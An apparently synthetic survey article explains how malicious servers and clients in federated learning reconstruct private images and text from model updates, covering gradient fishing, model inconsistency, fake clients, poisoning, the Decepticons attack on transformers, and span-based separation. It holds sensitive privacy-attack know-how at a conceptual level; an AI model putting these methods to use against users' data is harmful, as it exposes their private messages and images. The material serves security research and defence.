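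In the other test, Wen and colleagues used Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack on a pretrained ResNet-18. Fishing raised the best score from 14.0 to 17.4 decibels for batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, and from 14.6 to 17.6 for batches of 50. At 32 images, the typical error per pixel fell from 0.20 to 0.13, which still leaves a rough picture.

The fished images did not get worse as the batch grew, so batch size no longer limited their quality. The server still had to recover the 150,528 values of one photograph by gradient matching. A score of 17.4 decibels is within the range other groups reported for single ImageNet photographs, from 15.8 with the 2020 attack to 20.5 with the stronger 2026 attack. A better attack on single images should therefore improve the fished images too.

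Wen and colleagues also gave the server the labels and kept batch normalisation in inference mode, with running averages the server already knew. These conditions had made earlier honest-but-curious attacks look stronger. A malicious server can recover labels in other ways, but the image scores may be lower if clients normalise with their own batch statistics.

### Isolating one client under secure aggregation

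A malicious server can also isolate a whole client's update. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of all clients' updates, but it can subtract the other clients' contributions if it knows them. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) made every other client contribute zero by sending different models to different clients in the same round.

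The server sends the real model to the target and a model with "dead" ReLU layers to all other clients. The weights of these layers are zero and their biases are zero or negative, so they output zero for every input and their weights get no gradient. In a network with batch normalisation, the server can achieve the same by setting γ and β to zero. The sum of all gradients then equals the target's gradient, however many clients take part.

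The biases of the last layer are an exception. They still get a gradient from every client, because that layer usually has no ReLU. The server can ignore them. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, they make up 1,000 of about 25 million parameters.

The attack also works under FedAvg, where clients return their new weights. Suppose that, for some weight, the server sends 1.0 to the target and 0.5 to the other 99 clients. The dead model those 99 receive does not change in training, so they return 0.5 each, or 49.5 in total. If the sum from all 100 clients is 50.3, the target returned 0.8, so its training changed the weight by −0.2.

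This does not contradict the proofs for secure aggregation, which place no limits on the model the server sends out. The attack by Pasquini and colleagues needs no cooperating clients and no information about the data.

After isolating the target, the server still has to invert the target's update, which averages all the examples in the batch. As in federated learning without secure aggregation, gradient matching fails on large batches. To separate the images, the server can send the target a model with further changes, such as the weights used for fishing. Shi and colleagues report tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with batches of up to 512 images, but this does not mean that the server reconstructed 512 images.

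Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous version that suppresses the gradients of only a few weights, such as two out of millions. The server sets the target's model so that these weights have a nonzero gradient only if the batch has some property, such as containing a particular record. The server learns whether the property is present but does not reconstruct the data.

The attack sends clients different models, which is a weakness because they could compare what they received. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends such a check. The check would not stop fishing, which works when everyone has the same model.

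### Fake clients and shared noise

A server can also send everyone the same model and fill the round with its own clients. According to Shi and colleagues, Boenisch and colleagues proposed this in 2023. In a round of M clients, the server supplies M − 1. These send zeros or updates the server already knows, so the server can isolate the target's update.

Fake clients also weaken distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a little noise and only the sum has enough. In the version that Boenisch and colleagues attacked, each client adds Gaussian noise with variance

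σ²c² / (M − 1),

where c is the limit to which clients clip their gradients and σ sets the amount of noise. With 100 clients, the standard deviation of one client's noise is σc/√99, or about a tenth of σc. If the other 99 clients are fake and add nothing, this is the target's only protection. With 1,000 clients, it falls to about a thirtieth. A larger round normally hides each client better, but here it leaves the target with less noise.

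Boenisch and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews and on batches of 10, 20 and 100 CIFAR-10 images. They used the same six-layer fully connected network as for trap weights. Data is much easier to recover from such a network than from a convolutional one.

The server first has to get its fake clients into the round. Pasquini and colleagues note that a trusted registry of keys prevents the simplest method, which is to invent clients. The registry helps only if the server cannot add its own devices to it. One of the main security proofs also assumes that the server controls fewer than a third of the clients, whereas this attack requires control of all but one.

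### Solving for updates with participation records

According to Shi and colleagues, the server in Lam and colleagues' (2021) attack sends out the same model in every round and collects the sums of updates from changing groups of clients. It needs no fake clients or different models. If clients compute on the same data each time, their updates stay the same, and the server can treat the sums as a system of equations. Suppose that, for one weight, the updates from clients A and B add up to 5, those from B and C to 7, and those from A and C to 6. Then A must have sent 2, B 3 and C 4.

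The server must first work out which clients were in each group. Its device records show how often each client took part over certain stretches of rounds. For each client, it searches for a list of zeros and ones, showing whether the client took part in each round, that fits both these counts and the observed sums.

Lam and colleagues tested this with up to 1,000 clients under FedAvg. Each client trained a small convolutional network on 64 or 128 CIFAR images, in batches of up to 32. The conditions are restrictive, because solving for 1,000 different updates takes at least 1,000 rounds in which the model does not improve. Pasquini and colleagues add that the method is a poor fit for FedSGD, where clients draw a new random batch each round, and that it cannot work in large deployments where most clients take part only once.

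| Attack | What the server obtains | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient fishing | One example's gradient | 256 ImageNet photographs |
| Different models for different clients | One client's update | Batches of up to 512 small images |
| Fake clients | One client's update | Batches of up to 100 CIFAR-10 images |
| Participation records | Every client's update | 1,000 clients, batches of up to 32 CIFAR images |

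### What a client can recover by listening

A malicious client is much more limited than a server. It only ever sees the combined update, in which all the clients' examples form one batch, so secure aggregation doesn't restrict it further. With 50 clients and 32 images each, the attacker has to find its target among 1,600 images.

In the master's thesis *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data* at North Carolina State University, Wilson (2025) tested how much of its peers' images a client can recover without tampering. The attacker applies gradient matching to the combined update as if all the images belonged to one large client. The reconstructions were recognisable with eight clients and 16 ImageNet pictures each (128 in total). With 16 clients, only some were recognisable, and the others had distorted shapes and colours.

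These results depend on favourable conditions. The clients trained a small network, LeNet, and the attack took place after the first round. Each client used the same 16 images in all three local steps, and the attacker knew the labels and could guess the total number of images. The attacker also used image generators to improve the raw results, which were only 32 by 32 pixels. One of Wilson's two methods is designed to stay close to the raw pixels and improved LPIPS by 20 to 30%. The other produces sharp, realistic pictures that match the raw result in shape and general appearance, so their details may be invented.

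### Poisoning the model to expose one class

A malicious client can also try to make the shared model leak more. In 2023, Wei and others proposed such an attack, the only purely client-side one in Shi and colleagues' table. Wei and colleagues describe an attack with the same steps in their 2025 paper. The attack resembles class fishing. The attacker makes the model fail on one class, so that an image of this class produces a much larger gradient than the other images do.

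The attacker first trains a model on its own devices to perform badly on the target class. If it has images of that class, it changes the weights to increase the loss on them, then repairs the model's performance on other classes. If it has none, it starts by generating rough images of the class with the shared model. The attack should begin late in training, when the other classes have small gradients.

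Next, the attacker has to get the server to adopt this model. Many servers use robust aggregation, which rejects or plays down updates that look unusual. The attacker therefore sends a mixture of a harmful and an ordinary update,

δ = γ δ_bad / ‖δ_bad‖ + β δ_ordinary,

and chooses γ and β to bring it as close as possible to the previous round's combined update. It repeats this until the shared model is close to the bad one. After that, it runs gradient matching on each round's combined update and waits for an image of the target class to appear.

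The table compares this attack with three older ones that a client can run, all without robust aggregation. The ranges in one column cover the older attacks, and those in the other cover attackers with different knowledge of the data. PSNR is in decibels.

| Images | Clients × batch size | Older attacks | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32) | 10 × 32 | 5.1–5.9 | 10.2–11.1 |
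| Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64) | 10 × 32 | 6.0–7.0 | 12.7–14.0 |
| Caltech256 (112 × 112) | 10 × 8 | 4.4–5.2 | 15.3–17.5 |

The attack clearly beats the older ones, but its CIFAR-100 scores are below the roughly 12 decibels of a plain grey picture with the right brightness. The images do better on LPIPS, scoring 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for the older attacks. Four kinds of robust aggregation did not stop the attack in tests with up to 51 clients. Scores in those tests, including runs without robust aggregation, ranged from 9.2 to 17.3 decibels. The paper prints one example picture and score for each setting, so it is hard to tell how reliable the attack is.

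A more serious problem is that these tests included only one image of the target class in the whole round. If 50 clients have 32 CIFAR-100 images each and all classes are equally common, a round contains 16 images of the target class on average. When Wei and colleagues tried two and four target images on Tiny ImageNet, the scores ranged from 8.2 to 12.3 decibels, and features of similar pictures blended. A malicious server can separate such images by moving a cutoff along a feature, but this attack does not do so.

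Quality also fell as the researchers increased the batch size to about 250 images with 50 clients, and again as they added clients at a fixed batch size. They suggest that an attacker could compensate by poisoning the model more strongly, but they kept the strength fixed in these tests. The attack still sometimes worked in large rounds. With about 20 clients and batches of 128 Tiny ImageNet pictures, the examples recovered from a VGG-11 network scored 11.7 to 19.5 decibels. Shi and colleagues had found that earlier work left out clients with very different data. In tests of this condition, the score fell from 14.5 to 9.9 decibels as the differences grew.

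The attacker also needs more than one device. About 20% of the clients were malicious in most tests, and the lowest share that Wei and colleagues report as sufficient is 7.5%, or 75 phones in a round of 1,000. The poisoning can also be noticeable. On CIFAR-100 without robust aggregation, it lowered the shared model's test accuracy from 69.8% to between 62.0% and 64.9%, unless the attacker knew how the data in all classes were distributed.

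### Slowing down training

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a single malicious client that tries to hinder training as a whole rather than target a class, because the gradients of a poorly trained model tend to reveal more. The client can reverse the sign of its update, send random noise, or train on images with a false label and an added pattern, known as a backdoor. It then searches for everyone's images at once, trying several guesses about how the server combines the updates.

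The tests used ten clients with batches of 100 and five local steps. The data were 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). After ten rounds, a client that only observed had a typical error per pixel of 0.28 to 0.29 on MNIST and 0.34 to 0.39 on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the initial weights. The backdoor lowered these errors by only 1 to 11%.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey picture of average brightness has an error of about 0.31 on MNIST and 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST. The reconstructions are therefore hardly closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, than a grey picture is, though the examples that Yue and colleagues show have recognisable shapes. These examples look better than those from Geiping and colleagues' attack, which had errors of 0.41 and 0.43 in the first round.

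The backdoor improved reconstruction only slightly, and in a separate test without defences it lowered the model's accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 57.3%. Reversing the sign of the update tended to help reconstruction most, but it lowered accuracy to 48.1%. A drop of this size would probably alert the operator.

Yue and colleagues also found that some defences can help the attacker. Robust aggregation often slowed training and made reconstruction easier, even for a client that only observed. Noise for differential privacy had a similar effect in the first 20 rounds, though strong noise made reconstruction harder later. They estimated that a badly chosen defence improved the attack by 10 to 15%.

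### Why the scaling claim does not extend to clients

The experiments with malicious clients do not show that tampering lets an attacker handle arbitrarily large batches. A server with separate channels for each client recovered 5,290 of 6,400 small images from one summed update. Wei and colleagues' malicious clients recovered rough pictures of single images from rounds of more than 2,500 images, but features blended when several similar images had the target label. Their results got worse with larger batches and more clients, much like those of an honest-but-curious server. Wilson's passive client, which had a more favourable network and training stage, recovered more images from 128 than the tampering clients did from larger rounds.

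Tampering helps a server so much because the server can set each weight exactly, send each client a different model, and change the weights again in the next round. A malicious client has to push the shared model towards the weights it wants while other clients are also training it, and robust aggregation may reject the malicious client's updates.

A malicious client may be able to get around this limit. In most of Wei and colleagues' tests, the shared model ended up very close to the attacker's. A client with that much control over the model could try to install the last layer that Wen and colleagues used for fishing, which would let it separate images with the same label. It would have to get biases of around 1,000 past robust aggregation and replace the model again each time it wanted to move the cutoff.

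## Recovering text with a corrupted transformer

The attacks described so far mostly recovered images, but Shi and colleagues also made their scaling claim for text. They cite two malicious attacks on text. Trap weights worked on film reviews in a small fully connected network. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) attacked transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They changed only the weights and recovered thousands of words from a single update. Until then, researchers had generally thought that text was hard to extract from such models.

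### How a transformer represents text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, called its embedding, and looks up the embedding of every token in the text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers.

A token has the same embedding wherever it stands, so the model adds another vector that encodes the position. If "dog" is the third token, the network receives

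u = t_dog + p₃,

where t_dog is the embedding of "dog" and p₃ is the vector for the third position.

These sums then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, in which a token takes in information from other tokens in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which uses two linear layers to process each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, so the vector passes through unchanged if the output is zero. After the last block, GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position, while BERT, a Google model from 2018, predicts tokens hidden during training.

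### Why text seemed safe

The feed-forward layers use the same weights for every token, so their gradient is an average over all positions. For an attacker, one sequence of 512 tokens is like a batch of 512 images. Attention combines tokens from across the sequence, but the combining step has no weights of its own and so no weight gradient.

Gradient matching also works badly on tokens. They are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually the way it can adjust pixel values. The attacker has to adjust the embeddings instead and replace each one with the nearest real token at the end. An embedding that lies between two tokens may match the gradient well and still turn into the wrong word. Small adjustments also cannot easily move a word to another place in the sentence.

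Training on next-word prediction adds another difficulty because every position has its own label, which could be any token in the vocabulary, whereas an image has only one label. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, gradient matching got worse as the vocabulary grew.

However, a fixed vocabulary can also help the attacker, because a rough copy of an embedding, unlike that of a pixel, may be enough to recover the exact original token. Fowl and colleagues' attack uses this, as does DAGER, a later attack that recovers exact text without altering the model.

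### Early attacks by honest-but-curious servers

Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient matching in 2019 and briefly tried it on BERT in the same paper. *TAG* (2021) was the first systematic study of such attacks on transformers. Its attack added the absolute differences between the two gradients to the usual distance and gave more weight to layers near the input. On CoLA, a collection of short English sentences, it recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens, in any order.

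Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, tackled word order directly. Their attack alternates between adjusting the embeddings and rearranging the tokens. It may swap two tokens, move a token or a phrase, or move the beginning of the sentence to the end. It keeps a rearrangement if this lowers

D + αP,

where D measures the mismatch between the gradients, P measures how unlikely GPT-2 finds the text, and α sets the balance between them. LAMP recovered up to five times as many word pairs as earlier attacks. It was also the first to recover text from batches of more than one example. The tests mostly used classification tasks with two possible labels, so the attacker could try every combination.

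Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, report that TAG handles batches of at most one sentence and LAMP at most four. Their own attack handles up to 128 sentences because it does not use gradient matching. It recovers the set of words in the batch from the gradient of the embeddings, then uses the shared language model to build a likely sentence from those words. At each step it keeps the most probable partial sentences and extends them, with a penalty for repeated phrases. Finally, it rearranges phrases and words to lower a score that combines how improbable the sentence is under the model with how large a gradient the sentence would produce.

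Neither part of the score compares the sentence with the client's update, so the word order comes from the language patterns the model has already learned or from client text it memorised in earlier rounds. Given the words "Anna", "Ben", "owes" and "money", a language model can identify "Anna owes Ben money" as a sentence, but it can't determine whether the client wrote that or "Ben owes Anna money". Image generators had a similar weakness.

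Gupta and colleagues mainly aimed to recover one sentence from each batch, but by repeating the attack they recovered about a third of the sentences in a batch of 16. The ROUGE-L score of around 0.3 in the survey by Shi and colleagues is for this attack, so the typical reconstruction had less than half of the original wording in the right order. The attack depends on the embeddings' gradient, so clients that start from a public model and leave its embeddings unchanged during training can block it with little loss of accuracy.

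Fowl and colleagues note that gradient-matching attacks had succeeded only on sequences of fewer than 25 tokens. This fits the survey's view that honest-but-curious servers have difficulty recovering text.

### Which tokens the clients used

The server in *Decepticons* cannot add layers, because the clients' software checks that the model is a standard transformer. Instead, the server sends altered weights to all clients in a single round, recovers their text from the combined update even if secure aggregation is used, and then returns to normal training.

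The first stage requires no tampering. A token's embedding normally gets a gradient only if the token occurs in the text, as in the keyboard example that McMahan and colleagues gave in 2016. The server can also work out how often each token occurs. A model that predicts the next token is a classifier with one class per token, so the gradients for the last layer's biases reveal the counts in the same way as for image labels. The server has to correct for the average probability the model gives each token, but with 50,000 tokens this is only about 0.00002 in an untrained model. If "dog" is the correct answer five times in 1,000 predictions, the gradient for its bias is about −0.005, from which the server can calculate the count.

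Fowl and colleagues say these counts are over 99% accurate for models with such a bias. In their test of a small transformer on 13,824 tokens of Wikipedia text, however, the counts were 96.7% accurate, although the list of distinct tokens was 99.8% correct.

GPT-2 makes counting tokens harder because it has no bias in its last layer and uses the same embeddings to read and to predict tokens. Every embedding therefore gets a nonzero gradient, whether or not its token occurs in the text. But the gradients are much larger for tokens that occur, so the server can separate them with a cut-off. On the same amount of text, this method had 97.1% accuracy in identifying the distinct tokens and 93.1% in counting them.

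A list of words can be sensitive in itself if it contains a name or a diagnosis. But thousands of unordered words from many people generally reveal much less than the sentences they came from. Even ten different words can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders.

### Where each token stood

To put the tokens in order, the server needs the vectors that enter the first block, because each is the sum of a token's embedding and a position vector. The server knows all the embeddings and position vectors, so it can work out which token and position each sum represents.

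Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "barks", and the position vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) for the first place and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the second. If the server recovers (1, 0, 0, 1), the token must be "dog" in second place. Real vectors overlap, but they have hundreds of numbers each, so the right pair is usually easy to identify.

The server extracts these sums with the same kind of bins as in an imprint module, but puts them in the transformer's existing feed-forward layers. It first switches off most of the attention and feed-forward outputs, so that the same unmixed vectors pass through every block. It leaves one of the 768 numbers free so that a gradient can still reach the bins, and scales that number down so far that it hardly affects the rest.

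The server gives every row in the first feed-forward layer of each block the same random weights m, so each row computes m · u, a random weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector u. The biases rise from row to row and continue from one block to the next, so all the blocks together form one long series of bins. If a token is alone in its bin, the server can subtract the gradients of neighbouring rows and divide to recover u, up to a rescaling that the model applies before the layer.

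To space the bins, the server needs the mean and spread of m · u. It can estimate both from public text, and Fowl and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with 100 batches of random tokens instead.

Next, the server compares each recovered vector with all the position vectors and assigns each one to a different position, choosing the assignment with the best overall match. It then subtracts the position vectors and matches what remains to the token embeddings in the same way. It can limit this second search to the tokens found earlier or search the whole vocabulary. If a position is still empty because its token shared a bin, the server fills it with the recovered vector that fits best.

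### Which sequence each token belongs to

If an update covers several sequences, the server finds several tokens for every position and cannot tell which belong together. Even with two sequences of 32 tokens, there are 2³¹ (about two billion) ways to group the tokens. Attention is the only part of a transformer in which tokens from the same sequence influence each other, so the server uses it to mark which sequence each token belongs to.

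In normal use, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens in the sequence and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

The server changes the first attention layer so that every token has the same query, a large multiple of the first position vector p₁. The keys are copies of the tokens' vectors. Only the first token's vector contains p₁, so that token gets by far the highest score. For example, if the first token scores 10 and three others score 0, the first receives 99.99% of the weight. Fowl and colleagues used a much larger multiple, which leaves almost no weight for the other tokens.

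The server passes on only the first few entries of each vector as attention values. Every token in the sequence therefore receives the same few numbers from the first token, which serve as a mark for that sequence. The server reserves six entries for this in the smallest model and 32 in the larger ones. After extracting the vectors from the bins, it groups those with similar marks, then uses the remaining entries to determine the positions and tokens within each group.

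This design gives the same mark to any two sequences that begin with the same token. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English text, so about 25 of 512 sequences cut from a text at arbitrary points will begin with it. The server can still recover the tokens and positions in these sequences but cannot reliably tell the sequences apart. The problem should be worse for short messages, many of which begin with words like "I" or "the".

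### How much text the attack recovered

Fowl and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2 (124 million weights), BERT (110 million), and a three-layer transformer (11 million) that other researchers had proposed for federated learning. They counted a token as correct only if the attack recovered both the token and its exact position. For each setting, they averaged the results over 100 users.

The table lists the results for which they give figures.

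| Model | Text in the update | Tokens in the exact position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One sequence of 512 tokens | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 | One sequence of more than 1,000 tokens | Over 90% |
| GPT-2 | Article of 6,000 tokens, in several parts | 84.1% |
| Three-layer transformer | Eight users, sequences of 32 tokens | 90.6% |
| Not specified | More than 100 users, sequences of 32 tokens | Over 50% |

The result for eight users comes from a test in which the server added a little noise to the altered weights to make them less conspicuous. The noise hardly changed the accuracy.

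At 84% accuracy, the recovered text is mostly readable. The 6,000-token article was Wikipedia's entry on the Decepticons, the robots the paper is named after. The recovered version begins "Thehardcepticons are the main antagonists", which has one wrong token, but later sentences each contain several stray words.

Fowl and colleagues compared their attack with TAG, an honest-but-curious attack, by running TAG on the three-layer transformer with a single sequence. As they lengthened the sequence, TAG's accuracy dropped below 20% almost immediately and then approached zero. Their own attack remained accurate beyond 1,000 tokens.

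Both attacks were tested on the same model and text, but the comparison probably exaggerates the malicious server's advantage. TAG does not read the tokens from the embedding gradient, although any honest-but-curious server can. Doing so would reveal nearly all the words, even if not their order. Gupta and colleagues' attack does this, so it would have been a stronger baseline.

Some of the test conditions also favoured the malicious server. Fowl and colleagues switched off dropout, which a server can often do through its settings. With dropout on, accuracy for the 512-token sequence fell from 93.4% to 81.3%. They also used ReLU in the main tests, although GPT-2 and BERT normally use GELU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through. Bins work less well with GELU, but the server can compensate by enlarging the weights m, which gave similar results.

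All the tests used FedSGD. Fowl and colleagues assume that under FedAvg, the server can tell clients to take a single local step or can choose a learning rate that makes their updates behave like gradients. If the clients' software fixes these settings, the server cannot rely on either option.

### What happens when the bins fill up

As the amount of text grows, more tokens share bins, and the server recovers a blend of their vectors. The first errors are misplaced words, though the server can still identify most of the words from the embedding gradient. In an example with 16 sequences of 512 tokens, one reconstruction from GPT-2 begins correctly with "Ancient Egyptian deities are the gods" but soon continues with "hours thoughts in ancient final conception".

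The number of bins depends on the size of the model. GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each in the first feed-forward layer, so it provides 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 bins. The three-layer transformer has 4,608. The expected share of n tokens that are alone in one of k bins is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹, as it is for images in an imprint module. The table applies this formula to several amounts of text, including the two largest settings that Shi and colleagues list for the attack (512 sequences of 32 tokens and 64 sequences of 512). Fowl and colleagues plot their accuracy for large batches as curves and do not give numerical values for these two settings.

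| Text in the update | Tokens | Alone in a bin, three-layer transformer | Alone in a bin, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sequence of 512 | 512 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 sequences of 32 | 3,200 | 50% | 92% |
| 128 sequences of 32 | 4,096 | 41% | 89% |
| 512 sequences of 32 | 16,384 | 3% | 64% |
| 64 sequences of 512 | 32,768 | Less than 1% | 41% |

These estimates of how many tokens the bins separate can differ from the measured accuracy, because a token alone in its bin can still end up in the wrong position, and the server sometimes correctly guesses a token that shares its bin. For one 512-token sequence in GPT-2, the measured accuracy is 93.4%, below the estimate of 99%. For the 6,000-token article, the formula gives 85% if all the text was in one update, close to the measured 84.1%.

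The formula also predicts when more text stops helping the attacker. The expected number of tokens alone in their bins is about n e^(−n/k), which is largest when there are as many tokens as bins. For the three-layer transformer, this predicts a peak at about 4,600 tokens. Fowl and colleagues found that the number of correctly placed tokens peaked at around 4,096, both with 128 sequences of 32 tokens and with eight sequences of 512. In GPT-2, the number was still rising at the largest sizes they tested. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts a peak at 36,864 tokens, with about 13,600 of them alone in their bins.

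The survey's claim of arbitrarily large token counts therefore doesn't hold for this attack. A server that can add an imprint module can make it as large as the clients' devices allow, but here the server can use only the neurons of the agreed model. A model with more or wider blocks provides more bins, and the limit rises in proportion. The limit applies to all the clients in a round together, so secure aggregation over enough clients would exceed it. With 1,000 clients and 32 sequences of 32 tokens each, an update covers about a million tokens, or 28 for every bin in GPT-2.

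Smaller rounds are realistic. Fowl and colleagues cite a phone keyboard that Google trained on updates from 400 sentences averaging four words each, without further aggregation. By the formula, 71% of these about 1,600 words would be alone in their bins in the three-layer transformer, and 96% in GPT-2. The keyboard itself did not use a transformer.

Accuracy also varies between texts and between sequences in the same update. Random strings of tokens were noticeably easier to recover than ordinary English, because common words fall into the same bins more often. This puts passwords and identity numbers at greater risk, since they look more like random strings. Even when average accuracy was low, the attack sometimes recovered individual sequences almost perfectly.

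The server can also tell which tokens it has recovered correctly. The match is certain if a token's embedding and a position vector fully account for the vector from a bin, because no pair exactly fits a vector that is a blend. With gradient matching, an attacker usually can't confirm which tokens are correct.

The attack needs a model that adds position vectors to the embeddings and has biases in the feed-forward layers, which are used to set the cut-offs. GPT-2 and BERT have both features, but many later language models, including Meta's Llama family, encode positions inside the attention layers and leave out the biases. A server would have to find another way to separate and order the tokens in these models.

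## Separating image batches without altering the model

The malicious servers described so far keep examples from mixing. Since 2022, researchers have found that an honest-but-curious server can sometimes separate mixed examples using the ordinary gradient of a fully connected layer. On networks that begin with such a layer, one of these attacks recovered whole batches of 150 images almost exactly.

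### The span of the gradient

Each row of a linear layer's weight gradient is a sum of the inputs, weighted by their output gradients at that row. All the rows together form a product of two matrices,

G = D Xᵀ,

where G is the weight gradient, D has one column of output gradients for each of the n examples, and Xᵀ has one input in each row. (D here includes the division by the batch size.)

Every row of G combines the same n inputs, so at most n of its rows can be independent. In other words, the rank of G is at most n. If the columns of D are also independent, which requires at least as many rows as examples, some matrix D⁺ satisfies D⁺D = I. Multiplying both sides by it gives

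D⁺G = Xᵀ,

so every input is in turn a combination of the gradient's rows. The span of these rows, meaning the set of all their combinations, therefore contains the whole private batch.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). If their output gradients are 2 and 1 at the first row and 1 and 3 at the second, the weight gradients are (2, 1, 5) and (1, 3, 5). A third row with output gradients of 1 and 1 gives (1, 1, 3), which is 0.4 times the first row plus 0.2 times the second. The weight gradient matrix therefore has rank 2, from which the server can infer that there are two inputs. The server could recover the first input exactly by taking 0.6 times the first row and subtracting 0.2 times the second.

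However, the server does not know the numbers 0.6 and 0.2. Any two independent vectors in the same plane, including the two gradient rows themselves, could have produced this gradient with other values of D. To choose among these pairs, the server needs some further property of the inputs or the output gradients. But it now has to find only n² numbers, whatever the image resolution. For 20 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 400 unknowns instead of three million.

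Huang and colleagues proved in 2021 that the first layer's gradient rows are combinations of the images. The attacks below differ mainly in how they find the right combination.

### Separating images like voices

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to a party where several microphones record different mixtures of the same voices. Independent component analysis, a standard method in signal processing, can separate the voices without knowing how loud each one was at each microphone. The attack applies this method to the rows of the gradient G, searching for a matrix U such that the rows of UG are the images.

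The search favours images whose pixel values do not follow a bell curve, because mixtures of many independent signals tend to be closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. As in gradient matching, it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It also penalises similar rows in U, since it would otherwise return the same image several times.

The bell-curve criterion mattered least. Leaving it out raised LPIPS only from 0.081 to 0.092 in one test, while leaving out the smoothness penalty raised it to 0.368. The attack therefore relies heavily on natural images being smooth, and may work less well on other kinds of data. It does not need labels or batch statistics, though the researchers tuned its settings on one separate batch of similar images.

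They compared it with Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack on a small network whose first layer has 256 neurons. The table gives average LPIPS by batch size (lower is better).

| Images and attack | 8 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 0.283 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| CIFAR-10, Cocktail Party Attack | 0.101 | 0.352 | 0.521 | 0.610 |
| Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching | 0.182 | 0.620 | 0.687 | 0.720 |
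| Tiny ImageNet, Cocktail Party Attack | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.232 | 0.388 |

The Cocktail Party Attack did better on the larger images of Tiny ImageNet, whereas gradient matching did worse on them at batch sizes of 64 and above. Larger images add no unknowns to the attack and probably help it by supplying more pixel values for its statistics.

For convolutional networks, the attack first separates the features that enter the first fully connected layer, then searches for an image that produces each set of features. Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, a convolutional network with large fully connected layers at the end. Average LPIPS rose only from 0.483 for batches of 32 photographs to 0.509 for batches of 1,024. Gradient matching scored 0.536 for batches of 32 and 0.652 for batches of 256, and ran out of memory on larger batches on a machine with eight graphics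 processors.

A batch of 1,024 is ten times the honest-but-curious record given in Shi and colleagues' survey. But scores of around 0.5 mean that the reconstructed images are far from exact copies. The server separated the features well but lost most of the detail when it turned them back into images.

Bouros and Liavas added information from the biases. Dividing each row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a mixture of the inputs whose proportions sum to 1. With two inputs, all these mixtures lie on the straight line through both, which narrows the search from a plane to a line. They combined this constraint with gradient matching and applied it at every fully connected layer.

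With leaky ReLU, their attack scored an LPIPS of 0.092 on 128 Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 0.274 for the Cocktail Party Attack. With ordinary ReLU, it did worse, scoring 0.664 against 0.275, because at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to reveal the span of 128 inputs. The Cocktail Party Attack also recovered features better on VGG-16 without known labels for every batch size above 16.

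### Exact separation from the zeros of ReLU

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) showed how to find the right combination exactly, without assuming anything about what images look like. The attack needs a fully connected layer with ReLU. With ordinary random weights, about half of the layer's outputs are negative, so about half of the entries in D are zero.

Rows that contain only one example are rare in a large batch, so SPEAR looks for rows that all lack the same example. Suppose a batch contains A = (1, 0, 1), B = (0, 1, 1) and C = (1, 1, 0). In the table below, rows 1 and 2 contain only A and B. The vector v = (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to both rows, and therefore also to A and B. The dot product of any row with v leaves only the contribution of C.

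| Row | Output gradients of A, B, C (unknown to the server) | Weight gradient | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | (2, 1, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 0 | (1, 3, 4) | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 1 | (1, 3, 2) | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 4 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 0 | (3, 1, 4) | 0 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 3 | (3, 4, 1) | 6 |

The last column is exactly twice C's output gradients. The server did not use row 5 to calculate v, so the zero there shows that it chose the right rows. If it had started from rows 1 and 3, which together contain all three images, only the dot products for those two rows would have been zero.

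For a batch of n images, SPEAR picks n − 1 rows of G at random and finds the direction within the row span of G that is perpendicular to them. It keeps this direction if about half of its dot products with the rows of G are zero. One direction per image gives the columns of D up to scale. The entries in each row of D must add up to that row's bias gradient, which determines the scale. The server can then solve G = DXᵀ for the images. Finally, it checks whether these images would activate exactly the rows where D is not zero.

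The weakness is the guessing. A given image is missing from all n − 1 chosen rows with a probability of only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Finding every image takes roughly

2ⁿ⁻¹ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

guesses, which is about two million for 20 images and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Each additional image slightly more than doubles the work.

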